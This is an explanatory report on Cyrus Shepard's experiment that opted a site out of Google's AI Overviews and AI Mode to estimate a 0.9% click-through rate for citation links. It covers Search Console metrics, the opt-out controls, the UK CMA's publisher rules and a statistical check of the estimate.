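# The study that found a 0.9% click-through rate from Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode

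## How Google's AI answers link to websites and how clicks are counted

In *We Opted Out of Google AI Search* (2026), the search consultant Cyrus Shepard estimated that users clicked links to one website in Google's AI-written answers about 0.9% of the time. On 1 December 2026, Google began showing site owners how many clicks it had recorded from those answers, as Schwartz reported in *New Google Search Console Generative Al Click, Query & Impression Share Data* (2026).

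An AI Overview is an AI-written summary, with links to sources, that Google shows on its ordinary results page. AI Mode is a separate conversational search that replaces the usual list of results with an AI-written answer containing links. Shepard's 0.9% figure and Google's new report both combine the two, so the figure blends clicks from two rather different pages.

### What a searcher sees

According to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026), Google launched AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024 and had expanded them to 200 countries and 40 languages a year later. The links to websites inside an answer, called citation links, appear as small icons in the text and as cards to the right of it. Search Engine Roundtable noted in *Google AI Overviews Link Placement Makes Search Console Tracking Tricky* (2025) that clicking an icon changes the cards, and that the same search a minute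 later may bring up different ones. A site owner who searches once to check whether Google cites the site therefore sees only one of several possible answers.

Most AI Overviews appear above the regular results, which are Google's unpaid listings. PPC Land reported an analysis that found about 9% of AI Overviews outside position one. Google does not count ads when it numbers positions, so an AI Overview in position one can still have an ad above it. Google also sells ads inside AI Overviews and has tested them in AI Mode. These ads are separate from citation links, which are unpaid.

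A site can appear in both the AI answer and the regular results. Shepard's post includes a picture of a results page on which one site had three links in the AI answer and also the top regular result. Shepard thinks ranking first among the regular results is worth less than it was, because AI answers push those results so far down the page that fewer people click them.

In AI Mode, the answer replaces the list of results, so a site that the answer leaves out does not appear further down the page. Google began testing AI Mode in March 2025, opened it to all users in the United States that May, and reported more than a billion monthly users a year later. PPC Land reports that AI Mode queries are about three times as long as traditional ones. Google splits the question into subtopics and searches for each simultaneously, so a single answer can cite pages that would not have ranked together for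 any one query.

### Impressions, clicks and click-through rate

Google reports all of this in Search Console, its free tool that shows site owners how their sites perform in Google Search. An impression is counted roughly each time a user sees a link to the site. An AI impression is counted each time an AI answer shows a user one or more links to the site. A click is a visit that starts from one of those links, and the click-through rate (CTR) is clicks divided by impressions. If Google shows a gardening site's links in AI answers 2,000 times in a month and searchers click them 18 times, the site has 2,000 AI impressions, 18 clicks and a CTR of 0.9%.

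Google counts impressions differently for AI answers and regular results, which affects any comparison of the two. A regular result gets an impression whenever it is on the current page of results, even if the searcher never scrolls down to it. A link in an AI Overview gets one only if the searcher has scrolled to it or expanded the part of the answer that holds it, according to Google's *What are impressions, position, and clicks?* John Mueller, a search analyst at Google, said something similar about the AI reports in a reply that Search Engine Roundtable printed. He said that where a user has to activate something to see a link, the impression counts only once the user does so.

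An impression in an AI Overview is thus more likely to be a link that was on the searcher's screen, while a regular impression may be a listing at the bottom of a page that the searcher left after reading the top. This difference in counting favours the AI answers and may explain part of any gap between a site's CTR in AI answers and its CTR in regular results.

Google counts a click when a searcher follows a link to a page outside its own services. Clicking an icon that only rearranges the citation cards should not count, since the searcher stays on Google. If a searcher follows a link, comes back and follows the same link again, Google counts one click.

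In AI Mode, Google treats each follow-up question as a new query. If someone asks four questions in a row and sees the same site cited in all four answers, that counts as four AI impressions for the site. If that person then clicks once, the site's CTR for the conversation is 25%, even though the only person who saw the link visited the site. Long conversations can therefore lower the CTR even if readers are just as interested.

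### When one site appears more than once

AI answers often carry several links to the same site. According to *Generative AI performance report (Search)*, Google's help page for the AI report, two results from one site in the same AI answer count as one impression in the chart's site total. When the site owner sorts the table under the chart by page, however, each page gets its own impression.

Counting impressions by page instead of by site can halve a CTR. Suppose Google shows 100 AI answers, each with links to two pages of one site, and one searcher clicks a link. The chart shows 100 impressions and a CTR of 1%. Adding up the rows for the individual pages gives 200 impressions and a CTR of 0.5%. Both totals are correct, but only the chart's can be compared with another site's total.

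The older, overall Search report, which covers a site's whole performance in Google Search, also includes data from AI answers. *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) explains that Google kept this data there when it introduced the separate AI report. Because the AI report shows some of the same data, adding its figures to the overall ones would count the same data twice.

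When a site appears in the AI Overview and again in a regular result below it, the overall report counts one impression. According to Google's *Performance report (Search results)*, two results from one site for one query count once in the chart total, and Google describes the rule in terms of the whole results page in its notes on the data. Mueller confirmed in January 2026 that the rule holds for the same web address in an AI Overview and a regular result, PPC Land reported. The AI report also counts one impression. Shepard's example page, with its three citation links and one regular result, would thus add one impression to the overall total and one to the AI total.

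The overlap sets a trap for anyone who tries to work out the CTR of regular results by subtraction. Take a site that appears for 1,000 searches:

- For 600 of them it has only a regular result.
- For 300 it has a regular result and a citation link.
- For 100 it has only a citation link.

The overall report has 1,000 impressions and the AI report has 400. Subtracting leaves 600, but Google showed the regular result 900 times. If those regular results drew 9 clicks, their true CTR is 1.0%, but the subtraction gives 1.5%. Subtraction separates clicks more accurately than impressions, because each click is on either the AI link or the regular one.

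Average position has a related problem. All the links in an AI Overview share its position, and Google records only a site's highest position for a query. If a site's regular result is fifth but the site also has a citation link in an AI Overview at the top, Google records it as first. An owner who looks only at the overall report may then see an excellent ranking with disappointingly few clicks, and look for a fault in the page's title or description when there is none.

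According to PPC Land, a fault in Search Console inflated impressions for nearly a year, starting in May 2025. Inflated impressions make the click-through rate too low, so a site's rate from that period is a poor baseline for judging its current rate.

### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

Discussions of AI answers and web traffic tend to mix up three percentages. The first is the click-through rate of one site's citation links, the kind of figure Shepard estimated. The second, often called the zero-click share, is the share of searches that end without a click to any website from any part of the results page. The third is the change in clicks caused by showing an AI Overview, compared with what the same searches would have produced without one.

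An invented example of 1,000 searches illustrates the different ways of counting clicks. Google shows an AI Overview for every search, and no searcher clicks more than once. Of these searches, 270 end with a click on a regular result, 30 end with a click on a citation link, and 700 end with no click to any website. Without AI Overviews, 500 would have ended with a click. One cookery site has a citation link in 400 of the AI Overviews and receives 4 of the 30 citation clicks.

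| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CTR of the cookery site's citation links | 4 clicks ÷ 400 AI impressions | 1% |
| Searches ending with no click to any website | 700 ÷ 1,000 searches | 70% |
| Change in clicks caused by AI Overviews | 300 clicks instead of 500 | −40% |

All the rows describe the same afternoon of searches, but none can be calculated from the others. For example, if the cookery site rewrote its pages and took 8 more of the 30 citation clicks from rival sites, its CTR would triple to 3%, but the zero-click share and the change in clicks would stay the same.

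Or suppose that these were questions on which people seldom click anyway, such as how long to boil an egg, and that only 310 of the searches would have ended with a click without AI Overviews. The cookery site's CTR is still 1% and the zero-click share is still 70%, but AI Overviews have now reduced clicks to websites by 10 instead of 200, a fall of about 3%. The recorded data is the same in both cases because they differ only in what would have happened without AI Overviews. Google's new figures are welcome, but they therefore can't settle the argument over lost traffic. Wilson-Beales, who examined the new click data in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found* (2026), also says the reports can't show how much traffic AI has displaced.

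The cookery site's 1% also does not show whether the site gained or lost clicks overall. Without AI Overviews, it might have had 15 clicks from its regular results. If it now gets 8 from those and 4 from citation links, it has lost 3 clicks. If it had ranked too low to get any clicks before, the same 4 would be a gain.

The published figures for these quantities are as far apart as the invented ones. Shepard's click-through rate for one site is 0.9%. The web-analytics company Similarweb estimated that the zero-click share of news searches rose from 56% to 69% after AI Overviews arrived. People often repeat that estimate as if it covered all Google searches, but Search Engine Roundtable's report makes clear that it covers only news. The estimate also compares two periods, and other things about Google and its users changed over the same months. The researchers Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen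 tested the effect of AI Overviews themselves in an experiment and found that the overviews cut clicks to publishers by about 40%, as reported in Radsch (2026), *No Cure Without Evidence?*.

The Pew Research Center, an American polling and research organisation, found that 8% of users who saw an AI summary clicked a traditional link, half the rate of users who saw none (Fortune, 2025). This is the figure most likely to be mistaken for a site's CTR, but it covers clicks on all the regular results, whichever site they belonged to, while Shepard's 0.9% is for a single site. Comparing the two therefore doesn't show that regular results do nine times better than citation links. In the invented searches, the equivalent of Pew's 8% is 27%, or 270 clicks on regular results from 1,000 searches, and the cookery site's share of those clicks could be anything from none to all. Pew's comparison also doesn't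 isolate the effect of AI Overviews, since Google may show summaries mostly for the sort of question where people click less anyway.

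## The setting that removes a site from AI answers

Shepard could take a site out of Google's AI answers for 28 days because Google had recently added a setting that lets site owners opt out. Before that, owners could opt out only by damaging their regular results as well.

### What the setting does

The opt-out control is in Search Console's settings, under "Search generative AI". Google includes every site by default, but an owner can exclude theirs. According to Google's help page, *Search generative AI control*, Google then stops showing links to the site in AI answers. It also stops using the site's pages for grounding, which means looking up web pages while composing an answer and drawing on their content. According to Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, the setting covers features including AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI Overviews in Discover, Google's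 feed of suggested articles. An owner can't use it to exclude a site from AI Mode while keeping it in AI Overviews.

When a site opts out, Google still writes an AI Overview from other sites' pages, and it warns owners that the overview may resemble their own content. The excluded site's regular result may appear below an AI Overview that links only to its competitors.

Google tells site owners to expect the exclusion to take effect within one or two days, or longer for some content, because stored copies take time to clear from its systems. Shepard saw the site disappear from AI answers within an hour and return almost as quickly when Shepard reversed the setting. This result comes from one site, so an owner planning a test should allow for Google's slower estimate.

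Owners can also exclude only part of a site. Search Console divides sites into properties, each covering either a whole domain or only the addresses that start with a given prefix. A property inherits the setting of the one above it unless the owner overrides it. A newspaper could exclude example.co.uk and then include https://www.example.co.uk/recipes/, so that AI answers could cite its recipes but not its reporting. The prefix must match exactly, so a setting for https://example.com does not apply to https://www.example.com. An owner who overlooks this may find the site still in AI answers. Google does not yet offer a control for single pages, but the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has given it until 3 March 2027 to provide one.

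Google says it does not use the setting as a ranking signal, so an excluded site should keep its place among the regular results. In Shepard's example search, the site still ranked first after opting out. Google has also had a legal duty in the UK since 3 December 2026 not to penalise sites for opting out. It must not push their content down the regular results or present it in a way meant to discourage clicks, for instance by removing the snippet (the short description under a link). A separate UK rule, summarised in the CMA's *Fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026), bars Google from considering an opt-out when it ranks results.

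In its *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement*, the CMA prohibits ranking signals and changes of presentation whose purpose is to disadvantage sites that opt out, but it accepts that opting out may have "second order effects" on ranking that Google cannot fully control. A site could therefore drop slightly in the rankings without Google having broken the rule, and its owner would find it hard to tell why.

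Google warns that an excluded site will receive no impressions and no traffic from AI answers. That traffic consists of clicks on citation links, so the site's total traffic could change by a different amount. Some people who would have clicked a citation link may click the regular result instead, which would reduce the loss. Shepard, however, came to think that the regular results lost clicks too, which would increase it.

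Google sometimes places Top Stories, its row of news links, inside an AI Overview. Search Engine Journal's *What opting out of Google's AI search features means now* quotes Shehata of NewzDash, who thinks opting out will probably remove a publisher from Top Stories when the row appears there. Google had not confirmed this.

### What it leaves alone

The opt-out control has no effect on AI training. Google directs owners who want to opt out of training to Google-Extended, an instruction they add to the site's robots.txt file, which lists the parts of a site that crawlers may fetch. Google still fetches the pages with its usual crawlers and checks the instruction to decide what else it may do with them. According to Rijo's *Explaining Google-Extended* (2026), the instruction governs whether Google may use a site's pages to train its Gemini models and to ground answers in the Gemini app and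 in Vertex AI, Google's AI service for developers. It does not remove a site from AI Overviews or AI Mode.

A site whose owner sets only Google-Extended will still appear in AI answers. The opt-out control removes the site from those answers, but it may still appear in the Gemini app, which 9to5Google notes the setting does not cover. An owner who objects to all of these uses needs both controls. The CMA expects Google to respect Google-Extended when it trains the models behind AI answers, but does not require it to remove content it has already added to them.

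Google also continues to use an excluded site's pages to run Search as a whole, for example to understand the language of queries. Opting out doesn't override a site owner's other arrangements with Google, such as Google Ads or Merchant Center, which shops use to send Google their product listings. Google's AI answers can include product listings, so a shop's products may still appear there after it opts out.

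### The older ways out

Before this setting existed, site owners could already limit Google's use of their pages in AI answers with nosnippet, an instruction in a page's code that tells Google not to show a text snippet or video preview. According to Google's *Robots meta tag, data-nosnippet, and X-Robots-Tag specifications*, nosnippet also stops Google from using the page's content as a direct input for AI Overviews and AI Mode. Shepard wrongly writes that the only earlier way out of AI answers was to block Google's crawlers entirely, which also meant disappearing from Google Search.

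PPC Land's *Google adds AI Mode to robots meta tag documentation* (2025) reports that Google added AI Mode to its nosnippet documentation on 5 March 2025. That was about 17 months before the opt-out control became available worldwide. In May 2025, Google (2025) was advising site owners to use snippet controls to limit how its AI features showed their content.

Nosnippet should remove the link as well as the text. According to Google's *AI features and your website*, a page must be eligible for a snippet to appear as a supporting link in an AI answer. GSQi's *How to remove content and links from Google AI Overviews* reports a test that added nosnippet to an old blog post an AI Overview was citing. The link cards disappeared within hours to days, according to a case study described in *GSC AI Reports* (2026), a guide to the new setting by the marketing agency Digital Applied.

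What owners lacked was a way out that left their regular results intact. With nosnippet, a page keeps its regular listing but loses the description that might persuade someone to click it. The other controls have costs of their own:

| Control | Effect on AI answers | Effect on regular results |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking Google's crawler in robots.txt | Removes the site | Removes the site, by Shepard's account |
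| noindex | Removes the page | Removes the page |
| nosnippet | Keeps the page's content out | Removes the text snippet and video preview |
| max-snippet | Limits how much text Google may use | Shortens the snippet |
| data-nosnippet | Limits the use of marked passages | Keeps those passages out of the snippet |
| Google-Extended | Does not remove the site | None |
| Opt-out control | Removes the site's links and content | None intended, according to Google |

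Max-snippet lets an owner limit the number of characters Google can use. A limit of 20 would leave very little for an AI answer, but it would also shorten the description searchers see to about the length of "How to prune roses in". A limit of zero is the same as nosnippet. The limit doesn't apply if the owner has given Google separate permission, such as through a licence agreement.

The older controls can interfere with each other. Google has to fetch a page to find a noindex or nosnippet instruction in it, so it can't read the instruction if the owner also blocks its crawler in robots.txt. Google also says it may take several days to several months to revisit a page and notice a change to these instructions, whereas it acts on the new setting within days.

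Shepard's mistake does not affect the 0.9% estimate, but the difference between the controls matters to the experiment. If Shepard had used nosnippet, the site's regular listings would have lost their descriptions on the same day its citation links disappeared. Either change could have caused a fall in clicks.

Google removed its "AI features and your website" page in December 2026 and redirected readers to its general guide on AI search, as Schwartz reported in *Google Search Consolidated Its AI Documentation* (2026). On the old page, Google had presented robots.txt and the snippet controls as the way to manage a site's content in AI answers. In the new guide, Google says a site must be included under the Search Console setting to be eligible for those answers.

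### How the setting came about

Publishers first failed to get an opt-out in September 2025, when the American judge Amit Mehta, who had earlier found that Google illegally monopolised search, declined to order one. He had heard evidence about the controls Google already offered, but no publisher had testified. He did not doubt that AI had created new difficulties for publishers but wrote, in a passage Radsch quotes, that "there can be no cure without evidence to support it". His ruling therefore left open whether publishers needed an opt-out. Radsch argues that Agarwal and Sen's experiment has since supplied the missing evidence, too late for that case.

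On 20 November 2026, Radsch listed the European Commission and the Brazilian and Indian competition authorities as still examining how Google's AI search affects publishers. The UK had already imposed rules by then.

The CMA designated Google as having "strategic market status" in general search on 10 October 2025, which allows the CMA to set rules for how Google conducts that business. It proposed rules on publishers' content on 28 January 2026. Google then announced that it was developing a way for sites to opt out of AI features in Search, according to the CMA's final decision, *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026). The CMA imposed the requirement on 3 June 2026, and Google began testing the setting with some UK site owners the same day. Google says it was responding to publishers and creators and talking to regulators. The order of events suggests that the prospect of regulation strongly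 influenced its decision to offer the setting.

The requirement is in the CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*. The same rights apply to anyone who puts content on the web, from a one-person blog to a national newspaper. Google must let publishers withhold their content from training and from grounding, in Search and in its other AI services. Most of the duties took effect after six months, on 3 December 2026, but the page-level control is not due until March. The requirement runs until 10 October 2030 unless the CMA changes or revokes it.

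The CMA also bars Google from getting around an opt-out by obtaining the same content elsewhere, for example by knowingly paying another company to crawl the site. But Google may use open-source datasets of legally obtained content, so some of a site's text could still reach it indirectly.

Some respondents to the consultation, including Yelp and DMG Media, the owner of the Daily Mail, wanted separate controls for AI Overviews and AI Mode. One concern was that publishers may feel unable to leave AI Overviews because they are so prominent, and would then have to accept AI Mode as well. The CMA said it had not yet seen a convincing case for more detailed controls. However, it extended the rules to cover fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, after publishers warned that Google might otherwise use it to get around an opt-out from grounding.

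The CMA hopes that being able to opt out of AI answers will help publishers negotiate payment for their content. Whether it does will depend on how many can opt out without doing themselves too much harm. A publisher that threatens to withdraw has little leverage if other sites can supply much the same answer, and Google tells site owners that content similar to theirs may still appear.

The setting spread beyond the UK over the summer. Digital Applied says Google began acting on owners' choices on 17 June. In late July, Google's help page still described a release to a limited group. Herdl's *Search generative AI controls rolling out beyond the UK* says owners in the United States were reporting the setting by early August. Shepard dates the worldwide release to August. That release went further than the CMA required, because Google must provide controls only for AI answers shown to people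 in the UK.

### The duty to report clicks

The UK rules also required Google to tell publishers how people engage with their content in AI answers, by the same deadline of 3 December 2026. The legal notice requires "clear and detailed metrics" but does not mention clicks. In its interpretative notes, the CMA lists impressions, clicks and click-through rate, and asks Google to report them separately from regular results. The notes are the CMA's reading of the requirement, and Google may depart from them if it can show that it meets the requirement in another way.

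The CMA also expects Google to help publishers recognise these visits in their own records, so that they can judge the quality of the traffic. A click-through rate does not measure quality, because it counts a visitor who reads three articles and subscribes the same as one who leaves at once. However, the rules do not guarantee separate figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode. *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026), a summary the CMA published in August, describes the figures as aggregated across such features.

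Google's reports on AI impressions had reached sites worldwide by the end of August but did not yet include clicks, as Southern reported in *Google Search Console AI Reports Rolled Out Worldwide* (2026). On 2 November, a month before the UK deadline, Google said it had nothing to announce about adding more data, according to Southern's *Google Says No AI Click Reporting News Yet, Ahead Of UK Deadline* (2026). Some publishers, including the Daily Mail, were waiting for click figures before trying the opt-out, as Abu-Fadel reported in *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google's AI opt-out* (2026).

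Schwartz reported that Google began releasing the click figures to sites worldwide two days before the deadline. For about three months before that, owners around the world could remove their sites from AI answers but could not look up how many clicks they would lose. Shepard ran the experiment during those months.

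## How the 0.9% figure was obtained

Shepard first described the test on LinkedIn, where he called it a "small case study". Schwartz (2026) reported it on 30 October in *Google AI Overviews & AI Mode 0.9% Click-Through Rate*, with some clarifications from Shepard. Shepard published a fuller account on 5 November. Both accounts give the 0.9% figure, but they differ on how much of the site's visibility in Google came from AI answers, which affects the estimate of how much traffic those answers brought.

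### Twenty-eight days out of AI answers

Shepard ran the test on one site, his own. He wanted to know how much visibility and traffic it would lose by opting out of AI answers, and whether anyone was clicking its citation links. Before the test, the site got between 500 and 1,000 AI impressions a day. Within about an hour of opting out, it got none. Shepard opted back in 28 days later, and the impressions returned almost as quickly. He doesn't give dates, but the test must have taken place between August, when the setting reached sites worldwide, and the end of October, when Schwartz's report came out.

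Shepard told Schwartz that Google showed AI Overviews for the same searches before, during and after the test, and that the site was missing from them only during the test. The test therefore compares AI Overviews that link to the site with AI Overviews that don't. It doesn't measure how many clicks the site would have had if Google had shown no AI Overview.

The site's average position improved overall, which Shepard attributed to a couple of new posts and to people searching for the brand. On the pages with the most AI visibility, it fell when he opted out and rose again when he opted back in. Google records only a site's highest position for a query, so losing a citation link at the top would produce the same pattern as a ranking penalty, even if the regular result hadn't moved.

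### Estimating clicks by subtraction

At the time of the test, Search Console combined clicks on citation links and regular Google Search results into one total. While the site was excluded from AI answers, that total could include only regular clicks. Subtracting it from the total for a similar period when the site was included should leave the clicks from AI answers.

For example, if the site got 750 AI impressions a day, the middle of Shepard's range, it would get 21,000 in 28 days.

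| 28-day period | Clicks from Google Search |
|---|---|
| Site in AI answers | 840 |
| Site out of AI answers | 651 |
| Difference | 189 |

Dividing 189 clicks by 21,000 AI impressions gives a CTR of 0.9%.

Shepard's actual calculation was probably more elaborate. His post mentions only "some statistical analysis", but he told Schwartz that he had looked at the site's overall CTR and impressions and subtracted the known AI impressions. This suggests that he may have measured the CTR of regular results while the site was out of the AI results, applied it to the regular impressions while the site was in them, and counted any clicks beyond that estimate as AI clicks. Unlike a comparison of raw totals, this method would allow for the site appearing in more searches in one period than in the other.

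The overlap between Google's two reports would make such a method inaccurate, however. Subtracting every AI impression also removes searches in which the site had a regular result, so the calculation credits some regular clicks to the AI answer. The size of the error depends on how often the site appeared in both places, which Shepard doesn't report. If AI answers supplied a tenth of the site's impressions and half of those came with a regular result, this method would give 0.9% when the true rate was about 0.7%. If all of them came with a regular result, the true rate would be closer to 0.6%. Total impressions fell when Shepard opted out, so the overlap can't have been complete, and he may have corrected for it.

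Subtraction also estimates the net clicks a site loses by opting out, while Google's report now counts every click on a citation link. A site that opts out keeps some of those visits because some people click its regular result instead. The recorded CTR could therefore be higher than an estimate like Shepard's even if the estimate were accurate. The net loss is more useful to an owner considering opting out.

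### From 0.9% to a fifth of the site's clicks

Shepard gives a "reasonable range" of 0.7% to 1.1% around the estimate, but doesn't explain how he arrived at it. He thinks 0.9% is surprisingly high, because the site's overall CTR in Google Search is only about 0.4%. That overall figure includes the AI answers. The regular results alone have a CTR of about 0.35%, if AI answers supply 10% of impressions and 21% of clicks and the two kinds of impression don't overlap. Some of the gap may be due to Google's stricter rules for counting AI impressions.

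Shepard estimates that AI answers supplied about 21% of the site's clicks from Google Search. Southern (2026), in *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks*, led with this number, whereas Schwartz had led with the 0.9%. The share follows from three other figures:

Share of clicks = share of impressions × AI CTR ÷ overall CTR

In his November post, Shepard puts AI answers at about 10% of the site's impressions. That gives 0.10 × 0.9 ÷ 0.4, or 22.5% of clicks. The small difference from his 21% could easily come from rounding, since an overall CTR of 0.43% would give about 21%. In his LinkedIn post, however, he puts the share at about 8%, which gives only 18% of clicks, and he doesn't explain the change.

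The range around the CTR makes more difference than either:

| AI answers' share of impressions | AI CTR of 0.7% | AI CTR of 0.9% | AI CTR of 1.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 14% of clicks | 18% of clicks | 22% of clicks |
| 10% | 17.5% of clicks | 22.5% of clicks | 27.5% of clicks |

In the heading for this part of the post, Shepard attributes 20–23% of the site's "total traffic" to AI answers, but his own range for the CTR implies considerably more uncertainty. The percentage also covers only clicks from Google Search, so it excludes visits from newsletters, bookmarks and other search engines.

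These percentages are based on few clicks. At a CTR of 0.9%, 750 AI impressions a day produce about seven clicks. The site would get four or five on a day with 500 AI impressions and nine on a day with 1,000. If 750 is a tenth of the site's daily impressions, the site has 7,500 in all and, at an overall CTR of 0.4%, gets 30 clicks a day. Shepard's fifth of all clicks is therefore about seven of those 30.

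AI answers look important for this site partly because its overall CTR is low. A site with the same 0.9% CTR in AI answers and the same 10% of impressions from them, but an overall CTR of 2%, would get only 4.5% of its clicks from AI answers.

### The halo effect

Shepard expected to lose the clicks on citation links, but he reports that the regular results unexpectedly lost clicks too. He concludes that a regular result gets more clicks when the site also has a link in the AI answer, and calls this a halo effect, a term from advertising. He suggests that seeing a brand twice makes people trust it more, but says nobody is quite sure of the reason.

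Shepard puts the effect on CTR at around 2.3%. This must be a relative increase, because adding 2.3 percentage points to a CTR of about 0.4% would multiply it more than sixfold. A relative increase of 2.3% would raise a regular result's CTR from, say, 0.342% to 0.350%. It would also fit the 23% of clicks that he attributes to AI answers altogether. Citation links supply 21% of the site's clicks, and 2.3% of the 79% from regular results adds a little under two percentage points.

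In the invented totals above, the halo would account for about 15 of the 189 lost clicks. The other 174 would be clicks on citation links, giving those links a CTR of 0.83% instead of 0.9%. So the main estimate changes little even if the halo is real.

Shepard doesn't describe how he told the two kinds of click apart, though he may have had a way. Search Console gave only their total, which falls by the same amount whichever kind the site loses. He reports that the effect was strongest on the pages with the most AI visibility. A halo would be expected to produce that pattern, but the loss of citation clicks alone should produce it too, because those pages had the most citation clicks to lose.

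On LinkedIn, Shepard described the halo effect more loosely, writing that the more places a brand appears on the page, the more likely a user is to click at least one of them. That could be true without a halo effect, because each extra link is another chance of a click. The halo effect is the stronger claim that a citation link makes people more likely to click the regular result.

### Shepard's caveats and the missing follow-up

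Shepard warns twice in his post against assuming that his numbers apply to other sites. He notes that he ran a single experiment on a single site, and that visibility in AI answers varies greatly between publishers. He suggests using the findings as a "directional yardstick". Schwartz called the study "super limited", but had seen no similar data from anyone else, probably because other site owners were too afraid to opt out.

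The site was also unusual because Shepard had done a fair amount of work to win citations in AI answers, and in May he published a checklist for doing so. He thinks this may be why so many of the site's clicks came from AI answers. If so, it affects the 21% more directly than the 0.9%, since more citations raise the number of AI impressions but don't necessarily make people more likely to click. A site with the same two click-through rates but only 3% of its impressions in AI answers would get about 7% of its clicks from them.

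Shepard could now compare the estimate with the clicks Google records for the site, but as of early December he does not appear to have published such a comparison. The closest figure is for a different site. *Google AI Mode & AI Overview Click Through Rates Aren't All Bad* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Search Engine Roundtable's recorded CTR was 0.7% in AI answers and 0.4% in Google Search overall.

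## How far the 0.9% estimate can be trusted

Shepard has not yet published the clicks that Google recorded for his site, so readers can judge his estimate only by the size of the site and the design of the test. People almost certainly did click the site's citation links, but there were so few clicks that chance could have produced an estimate of 0.9% when the true rate was as low as 0.5% or as high as 1.3%. The evidence for the halo effect is much weaker, because the site gets too few clicks for a 28-day test to detect an effect as small as the one he reports.

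### Chance variation

Shepard doesn't publish his click totals or explain the range he gives around the estimate, so the calculation here is this report's own. It uses click totals derived from his rounded figures. At 750 AI impressions a day, these are 840 clicks in 28 days when the site appears in AI answers and 651 in 28 days when it doesn't.

A site's clicks vary from month to month even when nothing about the site or Google changes. If each searcher decides independently whether to click, the number of clicks in a period follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its average. The variance of the difference between two such counts is the sum of their variances. The standard error, which measures how far the difference typically strays by chance, is the square root of that sum:

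√(840 + 651) ≈ 39 clicks

The 95% range, about two standard errors either side of the estimate, is 113 to 265 clicks. Dividing by 21,000 AI impressions gives a CTR of 0.54% to 1.26%. By the same reasoning, AI answers could have accounted for about 15% to 30% of the site's clicks.

The assumption of 750 AI impressions a day makes little difference to the estimate. The CTR would be between 0.5% and 1.3% with 500 a day, the bottom of Shepard's range, and between 0.6% and 1.2% with 1,000 a day.

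The difference of 189 clicks is nearly five standard errors from zero, so chance is a very poor explanation for the whole of it.

Real clicks probably cluster more than the calculation assumes. For example, if a popular newsletter mentions one of the site's posts, dozens of people may look it up on Google the same afternoon. The test lasted exactly four weeks, so weekends should affect both periods equally. If other clustering doubled the variance, the 95% range would widen to between 0.4% and 1.4%, and the difference would still be more than three standard errors from zero.

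Shepard doesn't say how many days he compared with the 28 days out of AI answers. He could have used more than 28, and a longer baseline gives a steadier average:

| Days in AI answers | Standard error, in clicks per 28 days | 95% range for the CTR |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | 39 | 0.54% to 1.26% |
| 56 | 33 | 0.59% to 1.21% |
| 84 | 31 | 0.62% to 1.18% |
| 168 | 28 | 0.64% to 1.16% |
| Unlimited | 26 | 0.66% to 1.14% |

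The gains in precision soon shrink, because the opt-out period still provides only one noisy count of 651 clicks. Only more days opted out of AI answers would reduce that noise.

Shepard calls a range of 0.7% to 1.1% reasonable but doesn't explain how he got it. With an unlimited baseline, the 95% range rounds to the same figures, so his may be a 95% range based on a very long baseline. If he compared 28 days with 28 days, a range that narrow would contain the true rate only about 72% of the time. He may also have chosen the range by judgement.

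A long baseline has its own drawback, since weeks further from the test are less like the test period. A baseline that began before the spring would also include impression counts that Search Console inflated by mistake, which matters if he adjusted for impressions.

### What the subtraction can identify

The 0.9% figure treats the whole fall in clicks as clicks on citation links. But the fall also includes any regular clicks lost with the halo effect, and clicks that move to the regular result make it smaller:

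Fall in total clicks = citation clicks + halo clicks − clicks that move to the regular result

Shepard could observe only the left-hand side. The same fall of 189 clicks fits quite different values on the right, as these invented cases show:

| | AI CTR of 0.7% | AI CTR of 0.9% | AI CTR of 1.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation clicks before opting out | 147 | 189 | 252 |
| Regular clicks before opting out | 693 | 651 | 588 |
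| Total before opting out | 840 | 840 | 840 |
| Halo clicks lost | 42 | 30 | 0 |
| Clicks that move to the regular result | 0 | 30 | 63 |
| Total after opting out | 651 | 651 | 651 |

In the 0.7% case, the citation links had been raising clicks on the regular results by about 6%. In the 1.2% case, there is no halo effect, and a quarter of the people who would have clicked a citation link click the regular result instead. Search Console would have shown Shepard the same numbers in every case, 840 clicks and then 651.

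A quarter is plausible for a page like the one in Shepard's example, where the site kept the top regular result after its citation links disappeared. In searches where the site had only a citation link, no clicks would move, because the site had no regular result for people to click instead.

A test ten times as long would measure the fall in clicks much more precisely, but it still wouldn't separate the three quantities. Google's new click data provides one of them, the number of clicks on citation links. Subtracting that number from the fall in total clicks gives the halo clicks minus the clicks that moved, but not either number separately. A result of zero could mean that there were no clicks of either kind or that the two numbers were equal.

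One small complication is that, according to Google, a site's overall total counts only one click when someone clicks one of its links, goes back and clicks another. A searcher who followed a citation link and then the regular result would count once before the opt-out and once after it, so the subtraction would miss the citation click.

### Whether the test detected a halo effect

A lift of 2.3% on 651 regular clicks is about 15 clicks in four weeks, or one every other day. If Shepard had been able to count regular clicks separately, the standard error of the difference between the two periods would have been about 36 clicks, more than twice the effect. A lift across the whole site would have to be about 11% to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level.

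The site would need about 14,500 regular clicks in each period to detect a lift of 2.3%. At 23 clicks a day, that would take about 20 months out of AI answers and another 20 in them. Shepard calls the effect "small but significant" and the data "pretty compelling". If he means statistically significant, the sitewide totals can't support the claim. If his 2.3% is a share of all the site's clicks, it comes to 19 clicks instead of 15, which barely changes the result.

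His better evidence is that the effect was strongest on the pages with the most AI visibility. A concentrated effect is easier to detect because the comparison can leave out the other pages, whose clicks add noise. Suppose all 15 extra clicks went to pages that would otherwise get 100 regular clicks in four weeks. The standard error for those pages is about 15, so the effect would be one standard error instead of less than half of one. If the 15 clicks went to pages that would otherwise get only 20, the effect would be two standard errors, but the halo would have to raise those pages' regular clicks by 75%.

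A fall in those pages' total clicks would not establish a halo effect, because it would include lost citation clicks. A fall in their regular CTR would not establish one either, because the way Google counts impressions could produce it even if nobody changed their behaviour. Subtracting all the AI impressions also removes the regular impressions that overlap with them, so the calculated regular CTR is too high while the site is in AI answers and drops to its correct level when the site opts out.

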